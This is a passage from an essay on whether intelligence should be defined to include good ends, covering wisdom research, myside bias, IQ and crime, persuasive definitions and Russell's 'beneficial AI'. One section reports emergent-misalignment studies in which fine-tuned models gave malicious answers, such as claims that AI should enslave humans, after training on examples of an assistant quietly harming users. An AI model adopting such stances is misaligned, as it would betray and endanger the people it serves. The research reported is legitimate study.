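Researchers can also ask people to nominate somebody wise, though Dong and colleagues did not include nominations in their averages. In 1995, Paul Baltes and colleagues in Berlin found that a small group of prominent citizens nominated by journalists did about as well on the Berlin problems as clinical psychologists. A reputation for wisdom therefore seems to have some basis. But journalists can nominate only people they have heard of, and the adviser's neighbours would have picked a different sort of person. The people journalists have heard of are probably more educated and articulate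 than most, which could make wisdom and test ability look more closely related than they are.

The measures also correlate weakly with each other, usually between 0.2 and 0.4, so at least some of them must reflect only part of wisdom, or something else.

The true correlation between wisdom and intelligence is probably higher than 0.12, because Dong and colleagues averaged raw correlations, which measurement error tends to shrink. Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*, report that how wisely a person reasons varies from day to day at least as much as the average varies between people. The result of a single interview therefore depends partly on the day it takes place. *How Wisdom Emerges from Intellectual Development* gives a correlation of about 0.3. Even at that level, the person with the higher intelligence score would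 be the wiser of two people only about 60% of the time. Most of the research comes from rich Western countries, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

### Wise reasoning and well-being

The psychologist Igor Grossmann gives people letters to an advice column or newspaper stories about conflicts, and asks them what will happen next and why. Raters check the answers for six habits of thought, such as considering the other side's point of view, expecting that things may change, and admitting what one doesn't know.

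In *A route to well-being* (2013), Grossmann's group used this method with a random sample of Americans. People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with life, had better relationships, brooded less and tended to live longer. Intelligence had no association with well-being. The links with wise reasoning were modest, at about 0.17 for life satisfaction and 0.33 for brooding less, and some rested on fewer than 200 people. They also don't establish that wise reasoning improves well-being, since contented people may find it easier to see both sides of a quarrel.

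The link with happiness has not held up well. Dong and colleagues pooled the studies that used Grossmann's interview measure and found an average correlation of −0.01 with pleasure and satisfaction in life. There were few studies, so this doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

People can be happy without behaving well, and there is little evidence on whether wiser people behave better. Grossmann and Brienza say that wise reasoning promotes cooperation in public goods games, in which players decide how much of their own money to put into a shared pot. But Dong and colleagues found that wisdom measured by performance had a correlation of only 0.04 with agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness. They also expected wise people to be less narcissistic and found no link, though only four samples had measured both.

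### Arguing for one's own side

Grossmann and Brienza discuss several letters, including one from a woman whose husband shows political news clips to their guests. A wise reader might first notice that she may not know why he does it. An intelligent but self-centred reader might list every time he has annoyed her and build a strong case against him that makes the marriage worse.

Psychologists call this habit *myside bias*, the tendency to look for and judge evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. In *Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability* (2007), Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested it in 1,484 university students. The students rated how far they agreed with claims that their own circumstances might sway them on. One claim was that second-hand smoke is harmful, which smokers tend to agree with less than non-smokers do. If ability protected people from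 the bias, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have been narrower among the more able students. In eight comparisons of this kind, they found very little sign that it was.

They also ran an experiment in which American students read about a car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it when it was American. The more able students were about as biased as the rest. All the participants were at university, though, so a study that included people with much lower scores might find a stronger effect of ability.

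A review by Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak, *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), reached the same conclusion across many ways of measuring the bias. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) reports two studies in which myside bias strongly affected which false claims people believed, but was not reliably linked to any of 15 differences between individuals, including the inclination to stop and reflect.

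Clever people still seem better at avoiding mistakes in reasoning, except when they have a side to defend. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, say that their early studies found that almost every other bias was weaker in more intelligent people. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people a range of reasoning and ability tests, and found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factors underlying the two sets. This is a strong relationship, although the figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.12 for wisdom, because their method removes much of the measurement error.

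Some psychologists have gone further and suggested that ability makes partisanship worse, because people who are good with numbers can use that skill to explain away unwelcome data. The evidence for this is now weak. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2024) found that people interpreted figures about immigration to suit their politics, but found no sign that the most numerate were more polarised. It had only 746 participants, considerably fewer than planned. A study of a large American sample, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), also found no link.

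Knowledge may help more than ability. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, students who knew more about a topic and better understood how scientific knowledge works gave a more balanced set of arguments after reading both sides. People can learn both of these things, and intelligence tests don't measure them.

### Test scores and criminal convictions

Thomas Frisell and colleagues (2012) compared the intelligence test scores of 700,514 Swedish men, taken at conscription at about age 18, with their convictions for violent crime before and after the test. Men with lower scores were more likely to have a conviction. The regression coefficient was −0.19, and it hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the families' social and economic position. When they compared full brothers, it shrank to −0.10, so something that brothers share, such as their upbringing or some of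 their genes, seems to account for nearly half of the association.

Joseph Schwartz and colleagues (2015) found much the same pattern in Finland, among 21,513 men born in 1987. Offending fell fairly steadily as scores rose, with some departures from the trend at the very top and bottom.

These large studies of whole populations give the best evidence that ability and good conduct go together, but they count convictions rather than crimes. The man who poisoned his aunt has no conviction, so he would appear in the Swedish data as intelligent with a clean record. If abler offenders are better at avoiding arrest, the registers exaggerate the link. James Oleson tried to avoid this problem in *Criminal Genius* (2016) by asking 465 people with extremely high IQ scores what offences they had committed. They admitted to more than a comparison group did, but they had volunteered, so they may not be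 typical of very intelligent people.

Ability might also reduce crime without making anyone kinder. A man who does well at school can usually get a decent job, and then he has more to lose by hitting someone, which would explain the Swedish result.

### What a correlation can show

A correlation describes how two qualities are distributed in a population, so it can't show whether one is part of the other. A field's length and width both determine its area, even if long fields are no wider than short ones. Height and shoe size are closely correlated, but neither is part of the other.

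Sternberg's theory makes wisdom a component of adaptive intelligence by definition, so the low correlations for wisdom don't refute it. But they mean he can't defend the combination the way testers defend IQ, by pointing to how closely its parts correlate.

A low correlation is also consistent with intelligence being *necessary* for wisdom. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 100 have above-average ability, and that the group's only five wise people are among those 50. Every wise person in the group is able, but the correlation is only 0.23, about the same as the Berlin figure, because 45 of the 50 able people aren't wise.

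To find out whether two qualities are distinct, it is more useful to look for one clear case of someone who has one without the other than to take an average. Judith Glück, a psychologist who studies wisdom, recommends borrowing this method from philosophers in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (2020). To decide whether moral grounding is a component of wisdom, she asks whether a person could have either without the other. She concludes that a person could have moral grounding without being wise, but could not be wise without it, so she treats it as necessary but not sufficient for wisdom.

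The same method shows that test ability and wisdom are different things, however often they occur together. Plenty of students score highly but lack good judgement because they judge evidence by whether it favours their own side. But Glück's answers about moral grounding come from her understanding of the word "wise", so a larger sample wouldn't change them.

### Changing a language model's conduct

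Researchers can give a language model something close to bad values and then test whether it is still as clever, an experiment they can't run on a person. They do this by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and did not know about. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were malicious or hostile to people, including claims that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions, the figure was about 6 per cent. The original model almost never gave such answers.

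The flawed code was not enough to cause the change. When the researchers used the same code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the model's other answers stayed normal. The change seems to have happened because the original examples showed an assistant quietly harming the person it was supposed to help.

The change also differed from removing a model's safety training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model changed this way can still refuse a direct harmful request while giving worse answers to open questions. The change also affected some questions more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions would get bad answers from how the model processed them before fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning brings out existing tendencies more than it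 creates new ones.

Whether the model kept its abilities matters for the definition of intelligence. It did learn what it was trained to do, since it wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks. But Betley and colleagues left incoherent answers out of their count, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't show how much damage the training had done. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced clearer evidence later in 2025 by fine-tuning smaller models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, while 99 per cent were coherent. A model that gives fluent, relevant and malicious answers has not simply broken down, but coherence is a weak test of ability, and a full set of ability tests before and after training would be better evidence.

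The experiment is more informative than a correlation because the researchers changed the conduct and could compare the same model before and after. It doesn't show that a language model has values in the way a person does. A sceptic can say that the model learned to write like a villain, much as Heylighen's text predictor has to when it continues a crime novel, but people who use the model will still get the advice a villain would give.

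More capable models are not reliably safer from this. Betley and colleagues published an extended version of the work in *Nature* in January 2026, reporting that models gave bad answers up to half the time. The rates were highest in GPT-4.1, which is newer and more capable than GPT-4o. A more capable model may generalise more readily from a few thousand examples, including to conclusions nobody intended.

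More capable models tend to know more about morality. *Safetywashing* (Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models and found that those with greater general ability also did better on ETHICS, a test that asks whether various actions are wrong. Greater ability didn't bring the same improvement on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games where a player can lie, steal and seize power to win. Much better models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact figures are out of date. The difference between the two tests still matters, because a model can answer an ethics question from what it has read, but in the games it has to choose between behaving well and scoring points.

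If the newest models do behave better in such games, that alone won't show that ability improves conduct. The companies that build the most capable models also work hard to train them to behave well, so ability and good behaviour could rise together without one causing the other. To test whether ability itself matters, researchers would need to give models of different ability the same training in how to behave, then see which of them still behaved well when cheating gave them an advantage.

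## Whether good ends belong in the definition

Able people sometimes behave badly, and a language model can stay fluent while giving malicious advice. We could still reserve the word "intelligence" for ability that serves good ends. English has other words that include a moral condition. "Murder", for example, is a useful word even though not every killing is a murder. But we also need the word "killing", which leaves the moral question open. Whether we should define "intelligence" like "murder" or like "killing" depends on what would follow from each choice.

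### The case for including good ends

People admire intelligence, so whoever defines it has some influence over what people admire. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, calls it a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "cruel" and "tactful" as other examples. A head teacher who calls a pupil intelligent describes what the pupil can do and praises him for it. Schools give places and prizes to pupils they consider intelligent, and companies spend heavily on trying to build intelligent machines. If the word required good ends, schools might reward pupils for considering other people, and engineers who built a highly capable machine for cheating pensioners would have failed to build an intelligent one.

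Changing the definition may have less effect than this argument implies. A school could print Sternberg's definition in its prospectus and still choose pupils by their arithmetic marks. To change what pupils work for, it would have to change the entrance exam, which it could do without redefining intelligence.

Supporters can also argue that a neutral definition lets whoever sets the goals avoid scrutiny, which is Mudd's worry about optimisation. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, similarly describes the usual way of building AI as "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". Engineers who work this way can easily come to see the objectives as someone else's responsibility. Conn (2017), in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who thinks it isn't acceptable for developers to say they just make tools. Russell compares such developers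 to a civil engineer who designs a bridge and leaves someone else to worry about whether it stays up.

If the definition of intelligence included good ends, engineers would have to ask what a machine is for. But whoever wrote the definition would decide which ends are good. If the company selling the machine wrote it, the company could keep the machine's goal unchanged and define that goal as good.

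### How people have used the concept

Stephen Cave, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, asks what the concept of intelligence has been used for rather than what intelligence is. He argues that people have often used it, along with related ideas such as reason, to justify ruling over others.

Plato wanted philosophers to rule, partly because they learn quickly, which challenged the governments of his day. Aristotle defended the existing order. He argued in the *Politics* that people who lack reason are slaves by nature and that men should rule women because men have more reason. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans valued piety more than intelligence and justified kings by birth or divine right. In Cave's account, this began to change in the seventeenth century, when claims of mental superiority were useful both to republicans, who wanted to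 replace hereditary rulers with people of talent, and to colonisers, who wanted a justification for taking other people's land.

Scientists then tried to prove the ranking by measuring skulls and, later, test performance. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", thought the poor were poor because of inferior intellect and should have fewer children. Binet had designed his test to find children who needed special teaching, but American psychologists in the eugenics movement used it to rank everybody. During the First World War, they tested 1.75 million army recruits. In 1923, Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank northern Europeans at the top, Black Americans at the bottom, and other Europeans nearer the bottom than the top. Cave says this work contributed to laws that kept many Jews out of the United States as Nazism was growing. Brigham later admitted that his conclusions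 about race had no basis. Gatley notes that 33 American states passed laws allowing the sterilisation of "feeble-minded" people, and that doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people in mental institutions.

Cave takes no side on the science of general intelligence, and he thinks it would be quixotic to abandon the word "intelligence". His history shows that people can use a definition without moral terms for political ends. It doesn't show that a moral definition would have been safer, because the people who ranked others by intelligence also claimed to be morally superior. Galton wanted to breed people for moral character as well as ability. Cave describes how the Victorian clergyman Frederic Farrar justified the destruction of "primitive peoples" by claiming that they had added nothing to the world's knowledge or morals. If "intelligence" had required good ends, the colonisers would have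 decided which ends were good, and could have called the people they conquered unintelligent to condemn both their morals and their ability.

### Three ways to require good ends

A definition could require good ends in at least three ways:

- An *intentions* definition requires people to use their abilities for something good.
- A *results* definition requires them to bring about something good.
- A *judgement* definition requires them to be good at working out which ends are worth pursuing, whether or not they pursue them.

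A person can have good intentions, produce good results or judge well which ends are good without doing all three. A woman who gives her savings to a children's charity that turns out to be a fraud has good intentions, but the results are bad. A greedy developer drains a swamp to build a casino and rids the district of malaria, a good result he never cared about. A gambler who loses the rent money every month may still judge ends very well, because he knows that his children matter more than cards.

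Sternberg's work involves intentions, results and judgement. He defines adaptive intelligence as ability used *in the service of* the common good, which suggests that intentions matter. He points to the results of polluters' behaviour when he argues that they lack it. His written test problems mostly measure judgement.

### A word for dangerous people

A detective who suspects a man of poisoning his aunt needs to warn her colleagues that he is intelligent, so that they don't waste time looking for obvious clues. She couldn't use the word this way if it implied good intentions. Likewise, if the public thought a superintelligent machine must by definition want what is good, a warning about superintelligence would sound like a reassurance.

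Defenders of a moral definition can reply that the detective could say "clever", as Aristotle would have done. Russell himself warns, without using the word "intelligent", that a catastrophe needs only a "highly competent machine" and people who can't fully specify what they want. So we need some word for dangerous ability, but it doesn't have to be "intelligence". This is a good reply, but it ignores the difficulty of changing the definition. Psychologists have used "intelligence" without a moral condition for over a century, and anyone who read their work after the change would have to remember that the word used to mean something else.

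The Cambridge Blog's *Warning Intelligence Not Included* (2017) argues instead that machines need intelligence to learn what other people value, so the dangerous machines are those with too little of it. The post suggests we should ask whether to fear "supersilly robots". Many accidents do happen because a machine misunderstood something, but the poisoner understood that his aunt wanted to live. He didn't share her values, and more intelligence would only have helped him hide the crime. The post itself adds that people should be wary of giving autonomy to truly intelligent systems.

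A related objection is that a moral definition makes "intelligent but wicked" a contradiction, like "married bachelor". Researchers would lose a useful phrase, and also the useful question of whether intelligent people behave better. In the Swedish study of conscripts, men with higher test scores had fewer convictions for violent crime. If men had to be decent to count as intelligent, a link between intelligence and good conduct would be partly true by definition, and researchers would need another name for what the army had tested.

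We can avoid the contradiction by giving "intelligent" two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the word "artist", which in one sense applies to anyone who makes sculptures for a living, and in another only to someone who lives up to what an artist should be. People can call a hack sculptor an artist and also deny that he is a true one. They could likewise call the poisoner intelligent but not truly intelligent. This works, but it keeps the neutral sense of the word, as the objectors wanted.

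### Luck and disagreement

Suppose two doctors in different countries have identical minds, read the same carefully run trials and prescribe the same new drug. In one country the patients recover, but in the other a gene nobody knew about makes the drug fatal. A results definition makes the second doctor less intelligent, even though their minds are identical. Its defenders can avoid this by counting the results each doctor had reason to expect. Sternberg does something similar when he makes allowances for people who relied on the best evidence of their time. An intentions definition doesn't have this problem, since people with identical minds have the same intentions.

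Disagreement about the good is harder to avoid. A campaigner might persuade parliament to legalise assisted dying after ten years of patient and inventive work. Her supporters would think she had spared people terrible suffering, while her opponents would think she had put vulnerable people in danger. If intelligence required good ends, the two sides would have to rate her intelligence very differently, even if they agreed on everything she had done and how well. Her opponents would also find it harder to admit that she was a formidable thinker whose arguments deserved an answer.

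Supporters of a moral definition can point out that people agree about many cases. Hardly anybody thinks it is good to poison an aunt for her money, and examiners could fail the poisoner without deciding whether assisted dying is good. But a definition that relied on clear cases alone would only disqualify people who pursue a few terrible ends from counting as intelligent. We would still need a neutral standard to rank everybody else.

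### Stevenson on persuasive definitions

In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a persuasive definition as one that gives a familiar word of praise or blame a new meaning in order to change what people praise or blame.

His main example is an imaginary community in which "cultured" at first meant only "widely read and acquainted with the arts". People came to admire these qualities, so the word became a compliment. They then began to use it for people who had only some of the qualities, until nobody was quite sure whether a cultured person had to know about art. One member of the community cared about reading and art only because they can develop a sensitive imagination. It bothered him that people praised others for visiting museums and hardly noticed imagination. So he announced that the *real* meaning of "culture" was imaginative sensitivity,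 although nobody had ever used the word that way.

He wanted people to admire imagination instead of mere reading, so he changed the meaning of one word rather than reporting how people used it. Because the old meaning had become vague, his listeners didn't notice how much he had changed it. Stevenson compares such words to prizes that people award to the qualities they favour, and says that "real" and "true" are often signs of a persuasive definition. "True intelligence serves the common good" has this form.

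Stevenson didn't think such definitions were always disreputable, or that disputes about them were trivial. Some nineteenth-century critics said that Alexander Pope was not a poet. Their narrow definition of "poet" took an honoured title away from Pope and encouraged people to look down on him. To decide whether to accept it, readers had to think about Pope's work and about what they valued in poetry, so the choice wasn't arbitrary. For the same reason, the dispute over intelligence could matter even if it is only about a word.

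He also observes that when a definition isn't persuasive, the people offering it say they don't mind which word you use, as long as you recognise their distinction. Legg and Hutter could probably say this, since their formula would work just as well under another name. It would be harder for Sternberg, because if he agreed to call his four skills "civic wisdom" and leave "intelligence" to the testers, schools could go on praising pupils for the qualities he thinks schools overvalue.

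But the testers' definition influences people too. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, from the French research laboratory ICAR, discusses a later version of the example, in which two people argue about a friend. One says the friend lacks culture because he is poorly educated, and the other says his imagination makes him deeply cultured. Stevenson treats only the second speaker as persuading. ICAR objects that the first speaker also uses a definition to influence opinion of the friend, and has the advantage of using the traditional one. Lewis Terman likewise directed people's admiration towards test performance when he defined intelligence as abstract thinking, so it would be unfair to object to persuasion only when Sternberg does it.

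We therefore need a way to tell honest persuasion from the misleading kind. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, proposes that people who redefine a word should make clear that they are relying on their own theory, and should justify the change. When a lot depends on the new definition, they should also explain why they should keep the old word instead of using a new one. His example of an acceptable persuasive definition comes from Gandhi, who said that in a true victory the defeated do not hate the victor. Gandhi's listeners would have seen that he was recommending a kind of victory.

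By this standard, Sternberg's definition is mostly honest, because he uses the separate name "adaptive intelligence" and argues for it at length. A newspaper headline about his work such as "Polluters are unintelligent, says psychologist" would be misleading, because most readers would assume that he had tested some polluters. He is less convincing about why his idea should be called "intelligence", because his appeal to the founders of the field doesn't support including the common good. The remaining reason to use the word is its prestige, which does little to show that it fits.

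### How the three definitions compare

Some of these objections apply to only one or two of the three definitions:

| Objection | Intentions | Results | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| We need a word for dangerous competence | Applies | Applies | Applies only to people who judge ends badly |
| Luck can change the verdict | Doesn't apply | Applies, unless we count expected results | Doesn't apply |
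| Scorers must agree on what is good | Applies | Applies | Applies, though scorers can give some credit for the reasoning |
| "Intelligent but wicked" becomes a contradiction | Applies | Not quite, since a wicked person may do good by accident | Doesn't apply, since people can know better and still do wrong |
| The definition is persuasive | Applies | Applies | Applies |

A judgement definition, which counts judging ends well as part of intelligence, works best. It fits the idea of intelligence as an ability better than the others do, because people could judge ends well or badly in thought alone. But it assumes that some answers about ends are better than others, which many followers of Hume would deny.

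Including good judgement about ends in the definition of intelligence also achieves less than its supporters hoped, because people can judge well and still act badly. A gambler with excellent judgement can still lose the rent money, and a school that taught pupils to judge ends well might produce some who understand that bullying is wrong and bully anyway. A definition that required good intentions would exclude the bullies, but most of the objections apply to it too.

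### Adding a second word

Another option is to keep "intelligence" neutral and use a second word for whether it does good. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference of AI researchers and others, take this approach. The first principle is that researchers should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". This contrast makes sense only if intelligence does not have to be beneficial.

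The philosopher Patrick Lin supports the principle but told Conn that "beneficial" means different things to different people and that it is rare to benefit everybody. John Havens, who led a project on AI ethics at the engineering association IEEE, likes the added word for much the same reason. He thinks people tend to assume that anything intelligent is good, and that "beneficial" makes them ask who will benefit. Lin's complaint is the problem of the assisted dying campaigner again. A second word doesn't settle disagreements about what is good, but it lets two engineers who disagree about whether a machine is beneficial still agree on how capable it is.

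Russell has worked out this approach in the most detail. His argument, which appears in both Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* and Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, has three steps:

1. A person is intelligent insofar as what she does is likely to achieve her objectives.
2. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines, so a machine counts as intelligent insofar as what it does is likely to achieve the *machine's* objectives.
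3. Researchers should have aimed for beneficial machines, which act in ways that are likely to achieve *our* objectives.

Russell thinks the definition is reasonable for humans. He considers it a mistake to build machines that fit it, because people can't write down everything they want. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat. Russell therefore wants machines to start out uncertain about what people want and to learn it from how people behave.

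In an example from one of his slides, a woman values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. Her robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar, and treats every way of dividing the dollar as equally likely. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

| She makes | Value to her | The robot then makes | Value to her | Total |
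|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
| One of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |

Two staples would be worth slightly more to her at first, but the robot would take them as a sign that she strongly preferred staples. She does better by making one of each, which tells the robot that she likes them about equally. Russell and his colleagues have also proved that, under certain assumptions, a robot that is unsure what someone wants has no reason to stop her from switching it off. Her reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot was about to do something she wouldn't like.

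Russell calls a machine "beneficial" if it achieves people's objectives, but those may be terrible, so "beneficial" doesn't mean "good". A robot that learned only from the poisoner would learn that he wanted his aunt dead. Russell recognizes this kind of problem and suggests, among other things, that machines could ignore preferences such as sadism and envy. That wouldn't save the aunt, because her nephew isn't sadistic and would be just as happy if she died in her sleep. To protect her, the machine has to give weight to her wishes as well as his.

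But a machine that gives everyone's wishes equal weight may not please its owner. In an example in Science Focus, Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot for dinner, but the robot replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. So the second word raises many of the same moral questions as a moral definition of intelligence would.

People may also treat the second word as optional. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell objects to the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that somebody builds a system and somebody else then has to fix it. He prefers to talk about "making safe AI". He also says that the systems he proposes have made progress at helping people build things in the video game Minecraft but are not ready to replace commercial chatbots.

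If people admire intelligence too much, they could learn to admire it less instead of redefining it. A school that gave its main prize for kindness, for example, could change what pupils admire without changing what any word means. Stevenson points out that his reformer could have kept the meaning of "culture" and called culture fool's gold and imagination the real thing. Cave gives some reason to do the same with intelligence. He objects to a 2014 article, which Russell wrote with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, for claiming that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. He notes that people in the eighteenth century thought hard work and thrift mattered most.

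### Dropping the word in schools

Jane Gatley thinks that teachers should avoid the word "intelligent", much as they already avoid "stupid". She compares educational ideas to medicines, which can cure one problem and cause another.

The schools where Gatley taught gave new pupils a test of general ability and turned the results into target grades. They shared the targets with the pupils and later sent them to universities as predicted grades. A child with a low score could therefore learn at eleven that the school expected little of her, and apply to university at eighteen with low predicted grades. Gatley also argues that selection by test scores passes on social disadvantages while appearing objective. She cites a North Carolina report in which Black students scored 104 points lower than white students on the SAT, a university admissions test, after adjustment for other factors. Unequal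 schooling could produce this gap even if the test itself were fair, but a university that selects by the score will pass on the disadvantage in either case.

She considers three ways to repair the concept. Teachers could use Hand's everyday idea of an aptitude for theorising, but she thinks their prejudices would affect whom they saw as quick learners. They could adopt Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which include linguistic, musical and spatial intelligence. But most of these correlate closely with general intelligence, so a child who did badly on one would probably do badly on several. Or they could follow the philosopher Catherine Malabou, who treats intelligence as a community's way of solving problems. That avoids ranking children, but it doesn't help teachers decide which of them need support.

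Gatley proposes that schools judge pupils by their competence at particular things. Her example is a pupil who wants to study medicine. If an ability test predicts low grades, a teacher may tell the pupil that she is the wrong sort of candidate. If she has done badly in a science test, the teacher and pupil can talk about what went wrong and what help she needs.

This comparison is a little unfair because the teacher in the first conversation behaves worse. A good teacher could also respond to a low predicted grade by asking what help the pupil needed. But Gatley is right that the idea of competence makes this response more natural. People don't usually assume that a child who can't yet balance a chemical equation was born that way and will never learn. The belief that intelligence is fixed and inherited caused much of the harm in the history Cave describes, and the idea of competence doesn't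 imply that belief.

Assessing competence instead of intelligence is less likely to avoid the other harms. Teachers who are prejudiced about which pupils are quick may be just as prejudiced when they mark essays. A pupil who comes bottom in science can feel humiliated whatever the school calls the result. Gatley also observes that children in the top set for one subject in British schools are often in the top sets for everything. Pupils would notice this even if nobody used the word "intelligent". If schools added up the marks to get an overall competence score, pupils would soon treat it as an intelligence score.

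Judging children by competence may be even more unfair to those who have had poor teaching. American universities have used tests like the SAT partly because applicants come from such different schools, although Gatley doubts that the tests remove the difference. The child who joins a class knowing little and comes last in the first test has low competence, so a school that selected only on competence would turn her away. There is some evidence that ability tests can find children whom adults overlook. Broward County in Florida used to rely on teachers and parents to suggest pupils for its gifted programme. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano found that when the county began screening every second-grader, many more poor, Black and Hispanic children qualified.

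A school that wanted to avoid both the word "intelligent" and this unfairness could test the new pupil again after a term to see how much she had learned. It could then give her harder work without telling her or the class that she was intelligent. But it would still be choosing her for how easily she learns, which is what Hand means by intelligence.
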